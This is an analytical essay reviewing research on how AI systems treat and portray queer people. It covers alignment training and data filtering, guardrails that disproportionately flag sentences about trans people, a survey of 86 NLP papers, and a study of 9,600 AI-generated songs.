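A British government decision is better evidence for Weber. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among the critics of the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute had explicitly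 set aside the kind of harm Weber writes about. But its new priorities also included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and the government gave security and growth as its reasons, not fear of rogue AI.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The camps were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. This separation is a problem for anyone who wants them to cooperate, but it doesn't show that one has taken resources from the other.

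Campaigners might even do better to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more effectively than warnings about extinction. Weber's claim is therefore probably wrong about the public and unproven about institutions. Little else in the column depends on it, since ExampleCorp's troubles would be the same if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

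### Alignment training and cleaner data

Weber thinks alignment methods for LLMs are "moving in the right direction" but are "no panacea". In the Communications of the ACM column, they object that these methods leave harmful examples in the training data and add a signal to counteract them. Weber also argues that users can easily get around alignment, and that it covers only LLMs with chat interfaces, leaving out many other machine learning systems.

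Research on queer people supports the "no panacea" claim. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) studied four models, each at four stages of training. They had the models continue 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", then used a classifier to label how each continuation portrayed the person. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 13B produced negative portrayals of transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people 3.9 percentage points more often than of people with binary identities. Training on human preferences widened the gap to 9.5 points, or to 13.1 points when it followed fine-tuning on example answers.

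The results varied by model. In Pythia 6.9B, preference training alone cut the gap from 11.3 points to 8.0, but combining it with fine-tuning raised the gap to 15.5. These are small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Still, they show that training meant to make a model helpful and harmless can make it worse for a group its developers did not test for.

Others share Weber's concern about leaving harmful material in place. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) sums up the problem as "alignment is *not* unlearning" and proposes dealing with harmful text before a model sees it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford also judge filtering safer than relying on current safeguards added after training, though their concern is dangerous technical knowledge. Developers can combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model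 Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filtering sexual content and personal information out of the data and then giving the model separate safety training.

Whether deletion works depends on what a developer deletes. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a model trained without text related to biological threats stayed ignorant of them even when people tampered with it. The paper notes that filtering has not given the same lasting protection against toxic language. One suggested reason is that a model needs some grasp of abuse to avoid it.

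Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea by training small language models on clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Before any intervention, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained only on clean text, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. But its toxicity was easier to reduce. Li and colleagues found how the models represented toxicity internally and steered their activity away from that representation. Weak steering lowered the score to 16.3 for the 4chan-trained model, but only to 36.3 for the clean one. Preference training also worked better on the model that had seen 4chan.

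The experiment seriously challenges the assumption that removing harmful examples is always the better fix. But it used models with only about a billion parameters, and a low toxicity score doesn't mean a fair portrayal, as Midjourney's smiling stereotypes show. The experiment also doesn't suggest that pornographic pictures would have helped ExampleCorp's image generator.

Filters can also remove mentions of the people they should protect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web text. One that developers have used, based on a list of sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Another, designed to select high-quality text, removed more mentions of men than of women.

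*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on transgender people, compared four filters with three guardrails, which are programs that check prompts and outputs while a model is in use. The study sorted gender terms using categories from a 2021 Queer in AI guide that Weber co-wrote. The sexual word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often. A list of slurs flagged fewer sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it contained no words associated with trans people.

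The percentages are high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't measure how much writing about trans people a filter would delete from the whole web. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but two reviewers can't represent the public.

ExampleCorp has too few pictures left after it deletes the offensive ones, so Weber had seen that deletion is not enough. Recent proposals combine several methods. *Safety Pretraining* describes rewriting some harmful text with added context, because deleting all of it would throw away useful information. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests adding good examples of AI behaviour, putting bad ones in context and filtering only selectively. Buying photographs, as ExampleCorp does, is a costly version of adding good examples.

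### Facial recognition, personal data and ownership

Weber was more willing to reject facial recognition outright. They told The Globe and Mail that there are many reasons to say it is "just something we shouldn't do". A system trained on few images of trans people may mistake a trans person for somebody else or raise an alarm. At a border, officers may then take the person's appearance for a disguise and search them. Weber mentioned a trans friend for whom automatic passport gates had stopped working, though one anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is. They also said the technology works especially badly for women of colour, who are scarce in the data.

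When asked whether development should stop, Weber said that, as a researcher, they wanted people to keep building better systems but to ask when facial recognition is really necessary. Better data could reduce the errors but would not address their other objection, mass surveillance, because more accurate systems make it easier to watch people.

Weber was firmer about large stores of personal data, believing that neither companies nor governments should hold them. A democratic government might use a database of names, faces and movements harmlessly, but a far-right party could later win power and inherit it. Weber was thinking of the rise of such parties in Germany. The same risk limits how far collecting more data can solve the scarcity problem, since people hostile to queer people could use a large labelled collection of their faces to harm them.

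Weber proposes that the people most affected by an AI system should own it. Weber's favourite example is the Zizi Show, an online cabaret of deepfake drag performers. London drag artists who had lost income when the pandemic closed their venues used recordings of their own acts to create an AI drag queen that people could interact with online. Weber said the community controlled everything from the idea to the training data.

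Weber contrasted this with waiting for companies to hand out "breadcrumbs", arguing that businesses treat queer representation as decoration and cut it first when money runs short. The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD puts more effort into persuading companies. Its *Build for Everyone* (2026) offers AI developers recommendations for protecting queer people and representing them accurately. Weber welcomes such efforts but wants as much work to go into open-source projects, research and grassroots groups.

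The Zizi Show is a good case for community ownership because the performers already had the recordings they needed. A translation system or general chatbot needs far more text and computing power than a group of artists can supply, and Weber did not explain who would pay for these. Queer in AI itself has relied largely on corporate sponsors.

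## Studies of how AI systems treat and portray queer people

Weber bases the claim that AI systems now reduce queer people to a polished stereotype partly on a small experiment. They asked ChatGPT for a story about Thomas, who is straight, and for one about Thomas, who is queer, and collected 10 to 20 answers to each request. As Weber told The Globe and Mail in June 2024, the straight Thomas lived in a village or a big city, sailed a boat, adopted a dog or learned the guitar. His sexuality played no part in the stories, which never used the word "straight". The stories about the queer Thomas all had the same plot. He grew up in a small town and realized he was queer, for instance by dreaming of knights in shining armour. His community rejected him but later accepted him, and he ended up happy with a partner.

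The comparison does reveal a difference in treatment, because the other request mentioned that Thomas was straight and ChatGPT ignored it. This is true even if anyone who mentions that a character is queer wants a story about that. But the evidence is a handful of stories about one man's name from one chatbot, and in the interview Weber gave no counts and did not say which version they had used. Weber had described the test in a blog post, which they called recent in June 2024, so it was probably not "ChatGPT Calls Me a Dyke", their April 2023 post for Queer in AI.

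*A marked improvement for ChatGPT* (2023), another blog post, describes a similar test with neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "xe" and "xyr"). In 2022 its author asked for a story about Alex and "xyr" cat. ChatGPT switched to conventional pronouns and focused on Alex being trans, though it never mentioned being cisgender when the request used "he" or "she". By December 2023 the author saw a clear improvement. This doesn't contradict Weber, because a chatbot can use someone's pronouns correctly and still always write the same plot about them.

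Tint (2025), in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with queer slang and with prompts that treat heterosexuality as the norm. The heteronormative prompts could trigger the models' safety mechanisms, which led to neutral or corrective answers. Queer slang drew answers with more negative emotion. The safeguards therefore did not ensure equal treatment for people using their own community's words.

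In *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues used their own knowledge of the trans community to interpret models' answers. The models gave supportive answers even to very transphobic prompts. Some answers were openly transphobic, but the hostility was often subtle and took close knowledge of trans people's lives to recognize. The team wants developers to stop presenting transphobia as one side of a debate. Developers who want chatbots to stay neutral on political disputes would disagree, and the experiment can't settle the disagreement.

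The queer artists in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) found that generative models produced relentlessly cheerful output and avoided sexual content. They worked around these limits and still found the tools useful in some ways. Their complaint fits Weber's description of Midjourney's images of smiling people with rainbow flags.

None of these studies repeats the Thomas test, and the models Tint names all date from 2024 or earlier. The studies therefore don't show whether a chatbot from late 2026 would portray the queer Thomas sailing a boat.

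### A survey of 86 papers

In the *Queer NLP* survey, Weber and colleagues looked at what NLP researchers have studied about queer people and what they have neglected. They searched the ACL Anthology for ten terms, such as "lesbian", "transgender" and "lgbt*". The search returned 3,864 entries, including many duplicates and papers by people with the surname Gay. The team sorted these by hand and kept 55 relevant papers. They added 19 from the ACL's 2025 conference and others they already knew or found with scholarly search engines, for a total of 86. They excluded papers that only listed sexuality among many demographic categories.

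The ten search terms did not include "asexual", "intersex" or "non-binary", so the search could miss papers on those groups, though the additions by hand reduce the risk. One person read and labelled each of the 86 papers, and a second person labelled 11 of them again. The two always agreed on which languages a paper covered. They agreed about 90% of the time on whether it involved the people affected and whether it dealt with intersectionality, the way forms of disadvantage such as racism and transphobia combine. That rate is consistent with one disagreement on each of these two questions. The agreement is reassuring, but 11 papers is a small sample.

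Pronouns were the most common theme, with 25 papers (29%). Translation and coreference systems do worse with rare pronouns such as the German "xier", and with combinations such as "her wife". Another 12 papers (14%) dealt with slurs and identity terms. Hate speech filters often flag harmless sentences containing "gay" or "trans" but tend to miss hostile rhetoric that avoids such words. Thirteen papers (15%) dealt with stereotypes or under-representation.

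Weber and colleagues mainly criticize the field for reacting to other people's systems. Researchers show that an existing model is biased, but developers rarely adopt the remedies, which are often impractical at scale. Only two of the surveyed papers focused on reducing bias in language models. In one, researchers identified words that made the person described seem lower in standing and had an LLM rewrite the sentence without them. In the other, researchers trained a model on examples that reversed the usual stereotypes.

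Hobbs (2025), who later co-wrote *Queer NLP*, reviewed 55 articles that measure bias about sexuality and found that most did not clearly define sexuality. This makes their measurements hard to compare.

English appeared in 66 of the 86 papers (77%), alone or alongside other languages, followed by German in 15 and Italian in 10. All the machine translation papers involved translating to or from English, except one on a system for rewriting Portuguese. The team acknowledges that part of this imbalance comes from the choice of library. For example, Spanish researchers have organized competitions to detect "hope speech", meaning encouraging messages to queer people, which produced 8 papers in 2023 and 16 in 2024. These papers appeared outside the ACL's venues, and hardly anyone has studied the subject in English. The survey is therefore good evidence about ACL publications but weaker evidence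 about research worldwide.

Most of the papers also ignored intersectionality and left queer people out of developing or evaluating the methods. Of the 15 papers on detecting hate speech and similar language, only three involved queer people, although queer people receive the abuse and the filters block their slang.

*WinoQueer* (2023) is one of the exceptions. It surveyed queer people about the prejudices they face and turned the answers into pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the two sentences. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026) took a similar approach in German, with a dataset drawn from a survey of more than 100 queer German speakers. It addresses two of the gaps. The paper argues for starting from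 German speakers rather than translating an English test, because prejudice depends on culture as well as language.

Weber and colleagues also discuss people who don't want a system to classify them at all. Someone might leave the gender field on a form blank, or write in irony and coded language that software can't classify. Researchers find it hard to publish about such refusal because it is difficult to label and measure, as NLP papers require. According to the survey, every paper that specifically studied queerness relied on a list of identities. Weber's next study also used one. Some theorists conclude that queerness is incompatible with data science, while others want to rebuild the field's methods to allow for less tidy data.

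### From one sentence to 9,600 songs

For *Sounds Queer*, Weber and Andrew McLeod of the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology in Germany used Suno and Mureka, two online services that turn a short request into a complete song with lyrics and vocals. They chose these services because they could automate them affordably.

Each request followed the pattern "Make a [genre] song about a [sexual orientation] [gender term] [person]". One asked for a country song about a lesbian woman, and another for a metal song about a queer trans man. The slots for orientation and gender could stay empty. To save money, Weber and McLeod left out less common combinations, so "gay" appears only with "man", "lesbian" only with "woman", and terms such as "agender" only with "person". This gives 120 requests per genre:

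| Last word | Choices for orientation | Choices for gender term | Requests per genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| woman | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| person | 7 | 8 | 56 |

With ten genres, there were 1,200 requests. In October 2025, each service produced four songs per request, for a total of 9,600. The songs came in pairs with the same lyrics, so there are 4,800 sets of lyrics.

Weber and McLeod expected the identity terms to affect the music, but they found almost no effect. They used software to estimate each song's key, tempo, chords, instruments and mood, and found large differences between genres but none between identities. They concede that this software is not the best available and may have missed subtle differences.

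The singer's voice was the one exception, and only on Suno, which tended to give songs about a man a female voice and songs about a woman a male voice. The software classed Mureka's voices as male about 60% of the time, whatever the request. Weber and McLeod suspected that Suno had learned from love songs in which a man sings about a woman or the reverse. But first-person songs about men were even more likely to have a female voice, which doesn't fit that explanation, since a man singing about himself would have a male voice.

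They conclude that the services use the identity terms for the lyrics and largely ignore them for the music. That can't fully explain Suno's output, because "man" and "woman" clearly affect the voice. Both services are closed, so outsiders can't check how their parts work together.

Weber and McLeod used software that classifies voices as male or female to see which voices the services give to people outside those two categories. But they warn in the paper that such software misgenders people, especially trans and non-binary people, and Weber had told The Globe and Mail that labelling voices male or female reinforces stereotypes.

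### Proud, colourful and sometimes lonely

The lyrics were mostly positive. One of the two researchers read a random sample of 100 twice and labeled their themes. Self-determination was central in 53%, pride came up in 26%, and 25% mentioned hardship or not fitting in. This resembles the queer Thomas's story of rejection and acceptance. However, nobody else checked the labels, and with so many identities, the sample had only a few lyrics for each.

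The sample also came from the whole collection, including songs about straight people. One published example, a classical song about a straight cis man, has the line "Embrace who I am, Find joy in the plan". Naming any identity, even a common one, may be enough to produce a song about self-acceptance.

Asexual people, who feel little or no sexual attraction, and aromantic people, who feel little or no romantic attraction, came off worst. Weber and McLeod counted words related to loneliness:

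| Term in the request | Loneliness words per song |
|---|---|
| aromantic | 1.9 |
| asexual | 1.0 |
| gay | 0.2 |
| lesbian | 0.2 |
| pansexual | 0.1 |

A word count can't distinguish a song about being lonely from one about not being lonely, but the difference is large, and the reading of the sample also found solitude in these lyrics. Weber and McLeod object that such songs define people by what they lack, when the songs could celebrate friendship or community.

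Other measures give weaker evidence of the same pattern. Songs about asexual and aromantic people scored lowest on two of three word lists for positive and negative language. Such lists usually count "love" as a positive word, so even a cheerful song about not wanting romance may score lower. Because positive language can be patronizing, Weber and McLeod also measured regard, or how much respect a text shows for the person it describes. Songs about asexual and aromantic people again scored lowest. But the regard classifier was trained on short sentences about a single person, and the researchers did not test whether it works on lyrics, which are often in the first person.

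The word "lesbian" hardly ever appeared in the lyrics of either service, even when the request contained it. The word is more common in English books than "bisexual" or "pansexual", which the songs used more, so rarity doesn't explain its absence. Weber and McLeod suggest that a filter or alignment training may treat the word as pornographic, but they could not verify this from outside the services. They call the result lesbian erasure. The songs still depicted relationships between women, such as a woman who "dances slow with her girl by the fire", and lesbian songs ranked second for positive language on two of the three word lists.

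Songs often portrayed intersex people, whose sex characteristics don't fit the usual definitions of male or female, as "in-between". The words "puzzle" and "riddle" were also most common in songs about them, appearing about once every four songs. Weber and McLeod connect this to a history of treating intersex people as medical curiosities. Songs about intersex people also scored highest of all the gender terms for words associated with competence.

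The paper's criticism of mirrors is less convincing. Weber and McLeod argue that mirrors in songs about trans people imply that all trans people dislike their bodies. But "mirror" was also the most distinctive word in Suno's lyrics about cis people, so the image may result from naming any gender in the prompt.

### What templates can miss

*Sounds Queer* and the Thomas test both use template-based prompting, in which a researcher repeats a sentence with a word or two changed and compares the results. The method takes few resources and makes differences easy to count, and *Queer NLP* identifies it as the most widely used way to find bias in language models. Weber and McLeod discuss its critics.

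One objection is that hardly anyone asks for a song about a straight man, because people rarely state an identity they take for granted. A model's response to that request may therefore reveal little about how it portrays straight men. Indeed, Suno often took "straight" to mean direct or steadfast and wrote about straight roads and arrows. Weber and McLeod had anticipated this problem, so they allowed empty slots and treated them as meaning straight or cisgender by default.

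This helps, but the comparison is imperfect because a request with no sexual orientation could still name a queer gender identity, such as "trans man" or "agender person". By the table's counts, 10 of the 16 requests per genre without an orientation do so, so averages over all 16 don't describe songs about a person with no stated identity. Only three requests per genre left both orientation and gender identity blank.

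Critics also argue that templates catch blatant prejudice but miss subtler harm that depends on context. *Sounds Queer* partly answers this criticism, because loneliness and a missing word are fairly subtle patterns that became clear only across thousands of songs. But the team had to read a sample of 100 songs to decide which words to count, so it could easily have overlooked a stereotype in the rest that nobody noticed in the sample.

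The most important objection is that queer people may never write such requests. They may describe themselves with several words at once, or with slang such as "butch" and "bear", which the study left out. It also used only English and omitted identities from other cultures, such as the South Asian hijra. Weber and McLeod accept all this. They say they studied which harms are possible if someone uses these services to portray queer people, and do not claim to know how queer people use them. They care about these harms because stereotyped songs can reach the public and affect queer people who never used the software. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anyone hears such songs or changes their mind because of them.

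*Queer NLP* recommends looking for alternatives to templates. In a draft from shortly before the March 2026 version, Weber and colleagues wrote more bluntly that another dataset and another template were "not all that helpful", because developers would use them to tighten their safeguards and the models would become blander. The passage was among unfinished notes and the team removed it, so it should not count as their settled view. But it does describe a real risk for *Sounds Queer*. A company could respond by deleting every word about loneliness from songs about aromantic people, and songs that were just as stereotyped would then pass the next test.

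Weber and McLeod call research with queer users the obvious next step and cite *Un-Straightening Generative AI* as a model. The artists in that study could explain what they had wanted from the software, how they got around its limits and why they kept using it, which researchers can't learn by counting words in lyrics.
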